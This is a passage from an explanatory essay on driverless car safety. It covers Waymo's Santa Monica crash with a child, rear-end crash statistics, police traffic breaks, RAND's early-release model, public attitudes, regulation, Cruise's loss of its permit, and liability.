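In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman argues that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the risk before the girl was visible. A child appearing between stopped cars when school is about to start is a foreseeable event. He thinks Waymo's claim rests on a model like NIEON, the attentive driver described earlier. If so, the modelled human starts at the speed the Waymo had chosen, and the comparison can't show whether that speed was sensible. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), he adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

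There was plenty of warning that the street could be dangerous. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The regulator opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" in those circumstances.

William Riggs defended the car in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. He said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in a school zone, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. That is a fair point about average drivers, but keeping to the limit doesn't show that a driver was careful. The limit where the crash happened was 25 mph, and at that speed even the automated car would have hit her at about 21 mph.

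Some local writers think the car broke the speed limit. College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* says it was doing 17 mph in a 15 mph zone, but the NTSB places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of that zone. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. It may have been, but the published figures don't establish it. On the assumptions above, the car was about 6 metres past the end of the zone when the girl appeared. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could have reached 17 mph in that distance with gentle acceleration.

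College Towns makes a better point, that the car's reactions may have allowed it to drive a little faster than a reasonable person would. In the calculation above, the automated car could stop from 16 mph and the human from 13. Designers can use that advantage to make pedestrians safer at the same speed, or to make journeys quicker at the same risk to pedestrians. At 17 mph, the car had used up all of its advantage over a person driving at 13. Slowing from 17 to 12 mph would have added between five and six seconds per 100 metres, and the car had no passengers to delay. It couldn't slow down that much for every parked car in Los Angeles without obstructing traffic, but the delay is easy to justify near a school at half past eight on a weekday morning.

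In June, Waymo introduced a model better suited to the question, the Reference Driver, which Waymo (2026) describes as a benchmark for a "careful, competent" human. Unlike the older model, it can reproduce how a person drives in the run-up to a crash, according to *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026). It comes from research by Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Four of the paper's seven authors work for Waymo. The company could run the Santa Monica crash through the model and publish the speed at which the modelled driver approaches the queue. A low speed would support Koopman, and one near 17 mph would support Waymo, provided that outsiders could check how the model learned what careful driving looks like.

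Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release its video of the crash. NHTSA has asked the company how it maps school zones, how often each car drives through one, and how the software detects groups of children. In the public copy of Waymo's reply, the space under each of those questions is blank.

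## What changes while people and machines share the road?

How careful a driverless car has to be depends partly on what the people around it expect. Human drivers and driverless cars have to predict each other's behavior, and a car that obeys every rule can still surprise the driver behind it. Despite this, Waymo has so far had a better crash record than human drivers, but its advantage is smallest where the outcome depends on somebody else's driving.

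Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. People wave each other through at junctions, look at faces to see who is paying attention, and drift towards the lane marking to show they mean to merge. They also break rules in ways other drivers expect, such as keeping up with traffic that is slightly over the limit.

Software can learn to recognise many of these signals, but a car with nobody in the driver's seat can't return them. Suppose a driverless car and a human driver reach a four-way stop together. The car waits to see whether the driver will go, and the driver, who sees no face behind the other windscreen, waits to see what the car will do. Neither moves because both are being careful. If both then stop waiting at the same moment, they could collide.

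### Who runs into whom

Waymo's injury crashes show where other people's driving matters most. For some crash types, the table compares the number in Waymo's data with the number human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other road user involved | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
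| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary (follows from an earlier crash) | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

A self-driving car can avoid most intersection crashes on its own by yielding properly and braking when someone else runs a red light. It can do much less to avoid being hit from behind by a driver who is looking at a phone.

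The 48% is close to the 50% reduction in rear-end crashes we would expect for a car that never ran into anyone but got hit as often as any other car. In a two-car rear-end crash, one car hits the other, so an average driver is in each position equally often.

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended each other. The second figure suggests that the cars' driving style doesn't provoke crashes from behind.

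Waymo's injury data are less reassuring. If its cars also strike others 91% less often in injury crashes, then a total reduction of 48% means that other drivers hit them from behind only about 5% less often than they hit human-driven cars. Waymo's benchmark also includes the correction for crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark for front-to-rear crashes falls from 169 to about 115, and by the same reasoning other drivers would be hitting Waymo's cars about 1.4 times as often as they hit each other. These rates are inferred, because Waymo's totals combine crashes where its cars strike others with crashes where they are struck, and the 91% comes from a smaller set of crashes that includes minor ones. Taxis also stop more often than private cars, whoever is driving. Even with these caveats, the injury data leave the 40% in doubt.

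The trade looks favourable even on the pessimistic reading. With both benchmarks uncorrected, there would be at most about 30 extra rear-end injury crashes, compared with about 56 fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

### What the mix of crashes can show

Jang compared crash types using federal reports of 828 driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024. The comparison uses no mileage data, so it can't give crash rates. Turns across another vehicle's path made up a smaller share of the driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes in a national sample. The driverless share was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, depending on which crashes counted as serious enough to report. For crashes with no other road user, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share.

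In Waymo's injury data, driverless cars have about half as many front-to-rear crashes per mile as human drivers. Other types of crash fell further, so front-to-rear crashes make up about 48% of Waymo's total, compared with about 17% of the crashes human drivers would have had. That larger share could be misread as a sign that driverless cars are worse at avoiding these crashes.

For rear-end crashes, Jang used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which assumes that the cars that get struck are roughly a random sample of the cars on the road. Under that assumption, dividing the number of times a group of cars strikes others by the number of times others strike it measures the group's tendency to cause crashes. The ratio is 1 for human drivers. For driverless cars it was 0.121, or about one crash as the striking car for every eight as the struck car. Without Waymo it was similar, at 0.143,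 but there were so few crashes that the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45.

The weakness of the method is that a ratio can fall for a bad reason. Suppose a fleet strikes ten cars and gets struck ten times, and then develops a habit of braking abruptly, so that other drivers hit it 80 times. The ratio drops from 1 to 0.125, although the fleet hits as many cars as before. Per-mile rates can tell these cases apart. The figures from Teoh and colleagues give a ratio of 0.09 / 0.60, or 0.15, which is close to Jang's, and the low value comes mostly from the cars striking less. (The two studies use many of the same crash reports, so they aren't independent.)

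Jang looked for signs of abrupt braking and found none in rear-end crashes, where 52% of the automated cars were stationary at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. This check could miss some abrupt braking, because a car that brakes hard and is hit before it stops counts as moving. In same-direction sideswipes, however, the automated car was stationary 65% of the time and the human-driven car 6%. Many of these crashes apparently happened when someone misjudged the space around a stationary car.

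The study's finding on turns depends on a language model's reading of the companies' own accounts, and the model chose the right crash type only 74% of the time in the cases Jang could check. The federal data doesn't directly record turns across another vehicle's path, so Jang did a rough check using the vehicles' recorded movements. This supported the finding when driverless cars were compared with the ordinary human sample, but not after Jang reweighted that sample to resemble the conditions in which driverless cars operate.

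One apparent difference came from how Jang counted tows. Crashes while reversing looked ten times as common among automated cars when any crash that ended in a tow counted as serious. But companies tow their own cars after minor contact, because a car with a damaged sensor can't drive itself home. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes were left.

### The stop in Denver

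Cautious braking can shift risk onto the driver behind, depending on how hard the car brakes and how closely that driver is following. If two cars are travelling at 25 mph, one second apart, the gap between them is about 11 metres. If the front car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs a gap of about 6 metres, and so stops in time. If the front car brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the same driver needs almost 17 metres and hits it at about 20 mph. The law would normally blame the following driver for that crash, but it would not have happened if the front car had braked more gently.

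The Denver crash of 27 August 2026, in which a driver hit a van and pushed it into a stopped Waymo, doesn't fit this pattern well. According to CBS News' *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash*, the van's driver had stopped behind the Waymo and had time to sound his horn while other cars went around them. The driver who hit the van came up seconds later. "I look up, and my airbags are going off," he said. Waymo said its car had slowed steadily for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. If so, hard braking didn't cause the crash.

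The stop may still have contributed because there was no stop sign or marked crosswalk. Westword points out that Colorado law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians at unmarked crossings too, but many people ignore that rule, so drivers don't expect the car ahead to stop there. The car should still yield, but designers could have it slow earlier on such streets to give the drivers behind more warning. They could also check how often human drivers nearly hit it.

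### When people learn that the car will yield

People also change how they behave once they know what a driverless car will do. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball analyses crossing the road as a game of chicken. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, but the worst outcome for both is that neither gives way. Pedestrians usually wait because the driver might be distracted, drunk or aggressive, and they no longer have that reason to wait if a car reliably yields.

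As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian gains 1 unit of benefit by crossing now instead of waiting, and loses 10,000 units if hit. Stepping out makes sense only if the chance of being hit is below 1 in 10,000. The pedestrian therefore waits if human drivers fail to stop once in 1,000 times, but steps out if driverless cars fail once in 100,000 times. The driverless cars are 100 times safer in each encounter, but if people step out 100 times as often, just as many get hit.

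Millard-Ball expects pedestrians to step in front of self-driving cars with impunity, which could make city centres better places to walk. The cars would be slower because anyone could hold them up, and human drivers would keep an advantage in dense traffic. A city could respond by putting up fences and fining jaywalkers, or by reserving some streets for pedestrians.

The model assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars will yield and that these cars can stop, but neither is always true in mixed traffic. Someone who is used to stepping out in front of Waymos may do so when a human driver is in the next lane, and the braking distances in the Santa Monica crash apply even to a car designed to yield. So far, Waymo's 93% reduction in pedestrian injury crashes suggests that any such habit has done little harm. But driverless cars are still a small part of traffic even where they are most common,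 and few pedestrians have had much reason to develop the habit.

Field studies give small hints of how people will behave around driverless cars. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li, Sirkin and colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty as it passed 67 people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. People had little trouble dealing with the car except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. They seem to have relied more on the car's movement than on eye contact.

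Human drivers may be quicker to take advantage of automated cars than of cars driven by people. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (2022), a Dutch field test by Soni, Reddy, Tsapi and colleagues, found that people accepted smaller gaps when they pulled out in front of a car presented as automated, and left less room after overtaking it. In effect, they used up some of the safety margin the car's caution had created. The test was small, and its participants had little experience with such cars.

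People can also trust a driverless car too much as a guide. In April 2024 a Waymo pulled over in a coned-off area near a freeway ramp in San Francisco, and five other Waymos and several human drivers followed it into the closed road, according to the company, as reported in *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (The San Francisco Standard, 2024). In Austin, a human driver followed the Waymo that drove past a loading school bus. Drivers routinely take cues from the car in front, so one car's mistake can lead people to make a mistake they would not have made alone.

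### Orders from a police officer

Police officers and fire crews can suspend the ordinary rules of the road, often using improvised signals. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 near San Francisco so that debris could be cleared, a procedure known as a traffic break. Hogan explains that patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes and nobody overtakes them. There may be no sign or cone, so a newcomer to California has to work out what is happening.

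A driverless Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars during a traffic break. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, and an officer swerved into the gap. Rivers adds that it briefly drove on the shoulder. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, the Highway Patrol said the car eventually stayed back with the other traffic. The agency also said it had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

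Waymo hasn't explained how its software interpreted the scene. It may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles with a free lane beside them, where overtaking would normally be correct. Billy Riggs told the television station KGO that an automated car can identify everything on the road and still often miss the context (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026).

Hogan doubts the car would have hit anyone, since Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. That may be true, but a traffic break lets people work on foot in a lane they believe is empty. One officer can hold back six lanes of traffic only because every driver cooperates. The state cited the incident when it barred Waymo from its freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). But the regulator's phrase "imminent hazard" referred to the construction zones, as the statement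 in The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* shows.

Waymo's recall over manual traffic control, filed that same month, concerns an order that the car had recognised. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) summarises the filing. On 8 May 2026, officers were directing traffic by hand at an intersection. One signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped. Then crossing traffic hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. Waymo began sending a correction in mid-September, four months later.

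A person would remember the officer. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, since it discarded the woman's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. Keeping an order to stop in force until the officer cancels it could help, but officers sometimes walk away without releasing anyone, and a car that kept waiting would block the road. Engineers have to decide when an order has lapsed and whose orders count. Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer.

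A driverless car can cause deaths without a collision by obstructing an emergency crew. San Francisco's fire department logged more than 50 incidents in 2023 in which driverless cars interfered with its work. According to Police1, a Waymo in Los Angeles drove through a standoff in December 2025 while officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint. If a parked robotaxi delays an ambulance by two minutes and the patient dies, the death won't appear in any crash rate. Cities could measure this harm by having dispatchers record the cause and length of every delay.

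Police also have less power over a car with nobody in it. When a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in front of officers in San Bruno in September 2025, they had no driver to ticket, so they contacted the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can driverless cars get tickets?* (2025).

### How long the mixture will last

Mixed traffic will last for decades. Americans own roughly 290 million cars and light trucks and buy about 16 million new ones a year, so replacing them all would take about 18 years even if every new one were driverless from tomorrow. New equipment usually spreads more slowly because it starts as an option on a few models. The Highway Loss Data Institute found that a safety feature typically takes about three decades to reach nearly every car on the road.

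Robotaxis could take over driving sooner than private self-driving cars because each one drives much further. At 200 miles a day, a robotaxi covers 73,000 miles a year, about six times as many as a typical private car. But Waymo's planned 20,000 cars would cover only about 0.05% of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Reaching 10% would take about 4.4 million robotaxis. If the fleet doubled every year after 2027, it would reach that size around 2035, and people would still be driving the other 90%.

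A simple model shows what might happen to rear-end crashes along the way. Count a human driver following another human driver as 1. On the figures from Teoh and colleagues, a driverless car following a human-driven one counts as 0.09, and a human driver following a driverless car as 0.60. For a driverless car following another, multiplying the two gives about 0.05. If the vehicles mix at random and a share *p* of them are driverless, the total is

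(1 − *p*)² + 0.69*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.05*p*²

The table sets today's total at 100 and shows what happens if human drivers hit driverless cars more often than Teoh and colleagues found.

| Driverless share of traffic | Hit from behind 40% less often than other cars | Hit 1.4 times as often | Hit three times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 95 | 109 |
| 50% | 44 | 66 | 109 |
| 90% | 12 | 25 | 51 |

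The transition to driverless cars could in principle make rear-end crashes more common before it makes them rarer. While driverless cars are a small share of traffic, this would happen only if people rear-ended them more than about 1.9 times as often as they rear-end each other. Even the pessimistic reading of Waymo's injury data puts the ratio below that.

Traffic simulations suggest the same thing. In *Evaluating the safety impact of connected and autonomous vehicles on motorways* (2019), Papadoulis, Quddus and Imprialou found 12% to 47% fewer near misses when a quarter of the vehicles were automated, and 90% to 94% fewer when all of them were. But the automated vehicles could communicate with one another, and the simulated human drivers didn't change how they drove.

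Extra traffic could offset some of the safety gain. Waymo argues that its service could increase total crashes only if it raised total mileage by more than 80%, which understates its case. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, its cars could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before they had as many injury crashes as human drivers would have had. That calculation leaves out crashes among other road users caused by the added congestion.

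The harm prevented also depends on whose driving the cars replace. A robotaxi that takes a drunk driver home prevents more harm than one that replaces a sober taxi driver on the same street. The 0.60 figure comes from a period when few drivers had ever followed a driverless car, so it could improve as people learn to expect the stops, or get worse as they learn to cut in.

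## How safe is safe enough, and who decides?

Driverless cars will take decades to replace human drivers, so delaying their release could lead to later deaths that they would have prevented. But people injured by immature cars in the meantime gain nothing from later improvements. Setting a safety standard means choosing between the people who might be saved later and those who would be injured early, and countries disagree about who should make that choice.

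### The case for early release

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) estimates how many people would die on American roads with and without automated cars. Its companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures Kalra and Groves examined.

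| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Year the cars reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 futures, and over the short term in most of them.

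The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of deaths expected without self-driving cars, multiplied by the cars' share of all miles and by how much safer they are than human drivers. With 40,000 expected deaths, a 2% share and cars that are 10% safer, that is 80 lives. With a 50% share and cars that are 90% safer, it is 18,000. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, once the cars are common and much safer, and releasing them early saves more lives because it brings that point forward.

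A simplified version of the model shows which assumptions matter. It assumes that there would be 40,000 road deaths a year without self-driving cars, and that adoption and safety each increase by a fixed amount each year.

| Policy | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Release in 2020, 10% safer than human drivers | 840,000 |
| Release in 2020, 10% more dangerous than human drivers | 834,000 |
| Wait until 2040, 90% safer | 432,000 |
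| Wait until 2025, 90% safer | 864,000 |

The first and third rows have almost the same ratio as RAND's figures. The second row shows that safety at release hardly matters, because so few cars are on the road at first. By this arithmetic, a government should release cars that are worse than human drivers, as long as doing so makes them improve. The last row keeps RAND's assumption that people adopt a safer car faster, but shortens the wait from 20 years to five, which makes waiting slightly better.

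The case for early release depends on how much longer the cars would take to improve without it. RAND expected a long wait because the cars learn from driving, and small test fleets with safety drivers cover few miles. Waymo's record suggests that mass release isn't necessary. Waymo reached an 82% reduction in injury crashes with a fleet of a few thousand cars, although it needed public roads to do so. RAND's Kalra and Groves don't claim to know how long the wait would be, and users of their model must supply the pace of adoption and improvement themselves.

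Kalra also warned that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry and cost the most lives of all. She thought the right threshold probably lay somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles, and had worked on Google's cars. RAND says this had no influence on the report.)

### When a lower average is not enough

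A fleet can reduce the total number of deaths and still put some people in more danger. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines robotaxis that never kill a rider but triple the risk to pedestrians. In 2022, 7,522 pedestrians died on American roads, out of about 40,000 road deaths. If pedestrian deaths tripled to about 22,600 and nobody else died, total road deaths would still fall by 44%.

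Koopman calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots", which can also be places. In slides on Cruise's San Francisco service and its rivals, Koopman (2024) notes that 11 of 74 robotaxi incidents logged by the fire department happened in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Nobody can say whether 11 is too many without knowing how much the cars drove there and how often fire crews did.

The second objection concerns how a death happens. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that courts judge the facts of a particular crash, so a person who has saved 1,000 lives is still guilty of killing someone else. They want the same rule for software, so that a fleet's good average safety record wouldn't excuse a driverless car that runs a red light and kills someone.

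A car's average crash rate can also look good even when its driving automation makes it less safe. Suppose automatic emergency braking cuts a car's crashes by 30%, and its automation then raises them by 20%. The car crashes 16% less than an old car without emergency braking (0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84), but it would be safer still with the automation off. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. They cite an analysis of one supervised system whose early users had an 11% higher estimated crash rate with the automation on than with it off.

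Koopman therefore proposes several minimum conditions instead of one score. The cars should have no more crashes than comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver would, and not substantially raise the risk to any group of road users. They should also obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to, have no unrepaired safety defects, and never drive in a way for which a person would lose their licence. Once a car meets every condition, Koopman agrees there is no reason to wait for perfection.

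Waymo's city service does well on some of these conditions. It has far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, including crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists, so there is no sign that it has shifted risk onto them. It fails the condition on defects because Waymo was still working on its freeway correction in November 2026. Its cars had also entered lanes closed for road work, and nobody has measured the risk to the workers.

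A defender of early release could reply that strict conditions also lead to deaths. If a fleet would prevent 100 deaths a year but cause two extra deaths among road workers, banning it for shifting risk would mean 98 more deaths a year overall. Koopman and Widen accept that avoiding such transfers of risk may limit the safety benefit. In practice, regulators seldom face such a stark choice, because they can often prohibit the driving that creates the added risk and allow the rest. California did this when it barred Waymo from freeways but let its city service continue.

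### Is the human driver too low a bar?

Some critics think that being clearly safer than human drivers is still too low a standard. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard and favors spending the money on public transport instead. It cites an estimate by the transport researcher Todd Litman that drivers are killed at ten times the rate of transit riders.

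Whether that comparison counts against robotaxis depends on how their passengers would otherwise have travelled. If a car trip has a risk of 10 and a bus trip a risk of 1, a robotaxi that is 10% safer than a car has a risk of 9. It lowers the risk by 1 for each car trip it replaces and raises it by 8 for each bus trip, so it would do net harm if it took more than one passenger from buses for every eight it took from cars. A robotaxi with 80% fewer deaths than a car has a risk of 2, so it could take up to eight bus passengers for every car passenger before its riders were worse off overall. Nobody has shown that any robotaxi reduces deaths by 80%, and this calculation leaves out people outside the vehicle. But it shows that competition with buses would do the most harm under a 10% threshold, which looks generous to the industry.

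### What the public demands

Surveys suggest that people want much more than a 10% improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people to accept or reject various levels of traffic risk. To be accepted as readily as human-driven cars, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe. All the respondents lived in Tianjin, China, according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018).

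Half of them also wanted a risk about 100 times lower than today's. Insurance Journal (2018) gives the exact ratio as 350, measured against a global rate of 17.4 road deaths per 100,000 people. A rate 350 times lower than that would mean about 170 road deaths a year in the United States instead of 40,000.

This second answer reflects attitudes to human driving as much as to machines. If the ratio of four or five holds at that level of acceptance, half the respondents would also reject human drivers until they became 70 to 90 times safer than they are now. Yet the respondents presumably travel by road anyway. Since people can sincerely reject a risk on a questionnaire and still take it regularly, the ratio of four or five is probably the more useful result.

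*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021), which reported three studies with 4,566 participants, traced people's high safety demands for self-driving cars to two biases: distrust of algorithms and the belief that they drive better than average. According to The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?*, 5% of respondents gave themselves the score reserved for the best driver in the United States. People who thought they were only 10% better than average would accept a car that was 10% safer than average.

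Most drivers can be right to believe they are safer than average, because a few very dangerous drivers raise the average. Suppose 10% of drivers have ten crashes per million miles and the other 90% have two. The average is then 2.8, so 90% of drivers are safer than average. A car that is 10% safer than average would have 2.52 crashes per million miles. A driver from the safer group who switched to it would have 26% more crashes, and so would be right to refuse. A car with 80% fewer crashes than average would have 0.56 per million miles, which is safer than either group.

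American polls are also negative. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). In an August 2025 YouGov poll, 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver even if cost and convenience were the same. Familiarity might help, since 40% of those who had ridden in a driverless car were very comfortable with it, compared with 5% of those who hadn't. But people who already liked the idea were more likely to take a ride, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) found that drivers' comfort with robotaxis fell over time.

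A government standard might reassure more people than another crash statistic. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter rules, commissioned a poll in which 81% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, and 61% of all respondents said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Shariff and colleagues also suspect that the industry is misguided in emphasizing safety to win people over.

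### Who gives permission

Koopman (2023) described the decision to deploy driverless cars as the leading ethical issue they raise, ahead of any trolley problem. Legal systems differ mainly in whether a company needs permission before deploying its cars or is held responsible for them afterwards.

| System | Before release | Standard for the driving | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal law | The maker certifies its own vehicle | No unreasonable risk | Investigation and recall |
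| California | The state issues permits for testing and for public service | The company must satisfy the state that the cars are safe | Restriction or loss of the permit |
| Britain (2024 Act) | The government authorises the vehicle | As safe as a careful and competent human driver, or safer | Penalties or loss of authorisation |
| UN draft regulation | An approval authority reviews tests and a safety case | A competent and careful human driver | Reporting and correction |
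| China | The national ministry approves models in a pilot scheme, and cities license fleets | Tests and conditions set by the authorities | Suspension |

American federal law has detailed standards for brakes, mirrors and airbags but none for how well software drives. In June 2026 the government proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. A month later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the government was also working on requirements for how the cars behave.

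For now, the main federal tool is the recall, which works only when somebody can identify a fault. Koopman imagines a city in which every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The roads would be more dangerous than today's, but there would be no particular defect to justify a recall.

A permit puts the burden of proof on the company. California's DMV didn't have to show that Waymo's freeway driving had hurt anyone, and Waymo must now show that it has corrected the problem. The state's April 2026 rules allow measures short of suspension, such as limits on where, when and how fast a fleet may drive. They also implement a law that lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice gives the DMV a record to act on, but it isn't a fine.

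California's permit requirements clearly haven't kept Waymo out, since well over half of its rides take place there. The state counted about 357,000 rides a week in September, and CBS News quotes the company's figure of more than half a million a week across all its cities. Waymo might have grown faster without the permits, but California is poor evidence for the usual objection that permits slow innovation.

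Britain's standard is stricter than RAND's 10%, because a careful and competent driver is never drunk and doesn't text. But "careful and competent" is hard to turn into a test. An earlier UN rule for automated lane keeping, Regulation 157, did so for situations where another car cuts in. The rule is based on a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the automated car must avoid any collision that this driver would avoid. That makes the standard measurable, but like Waymo's older NIEON model, it tests only reactions. The government plans to bring the British system fully into force in the second half of 2027.

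### What Congress has done

Congress has debated national rules since at least 2017 without enacting any. The latest attempt for cars, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, passed a House panel 12 to 11 in February, according to Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*. It would require a federal safety standard by September 2027. It would also stop states from prohibiting automated driving systems in whole or in part, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving bill greenlights revenue-generating rigs* (2026).

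Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that the bill would override state rules before any federal ones existed. That is a serious flaw, because the state with the strictest permits has also been the quickest to act on construction zones. The discussion draft included a better provision, which would have made companies report every quarter the miles they drove in paid service, according to FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking*. Researchers could then have calculated crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

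Driverless trucks have more support. In May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a transport bill that would give the government two years to write a safety standard for them, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). Makers would have to show in a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as those with a human driver, but they would still certify their own trucks. Neither bill had become law by June 2026.

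### How Cruise lost its permit

California's DMV had already lost some confidence in Cruise before the crash that ended its service. After a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in San Francisco in August 2023, the agency asked the company to halve its active fleet (Koopman, 2024).

On the night of 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The software was designed to pull the car out of traffic after a minor collision, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. The other driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

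Pulling over after a small bump is sensible, since a stopped car blocks the road. The software made the wrong choice because it failed to locate the woman, although her legs were in view of a side camera.

Cruise met officials the next day. Its staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it to the DMV, relying on a video to show it. The DMV said it saw only the part up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play the whole video and that a poor internet connection had probably interfered. It found no intention to deceive the officials in those meetings but blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to NHTSA and its statements to journalists.

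The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars and lost its chief executive within a month. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to federal investigators. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, ended the robotaxi business in December 2024.

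The fines came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial beside that investment. Losing permission to operate hurt Cruise more, and a full account on the first day might have prevented some of that harm. Cruise could correct the pull-over software, as its recall was meant to do, but a software update could not make officials trust its reports again. Regulators depend on companies for mileage, video and much of the explanation of each crash, so they have good reason to punish concealment more heavily than an honest mistake.

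When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company reported the crash and published its own account within days, and California let it keep operating. But the girl had minor injuries, and the car moved to the side of the road only after she had walked clear, so better disclosure explains only part of why California treated the two cases differently.

### Who is liable when no one is driving

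After a robotaxi crash, an injured person normally claims against the company that operates the car. In the Benavides case, a jury could divide the blame between Tesla and an inattentive driver. A robotaxi has no driver, so its operator can't blame a passenger for not watching the road, though it may still blame other road users, the carmaker or a supplier.

American law gives a crash victim two main ways to seek compensation. Under product liability, the victim has to show that the car was defective, which can require experts to examine its software and explain how a different design would have avoided the crash. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the car was driven with less care than an ordinary prudent person would have taken. When a car runs a red light, negligence is much cheaper to prove than a defect. But courts developed negligence law to judge people, and how it applies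 to software is unsettled. Koopman and Widen propose holding the computer driver to the same standard as a human driver and making the manufacturer responsible when the computer falls short.

Their proposal would help most in ordinary crashes, where the damages may be smaller than the cost of analysing a neural network. It would also avoid the odd result that someone injured by a careless human driver could recover money more easily than someone injured by a machine that drove in exactly the same way.

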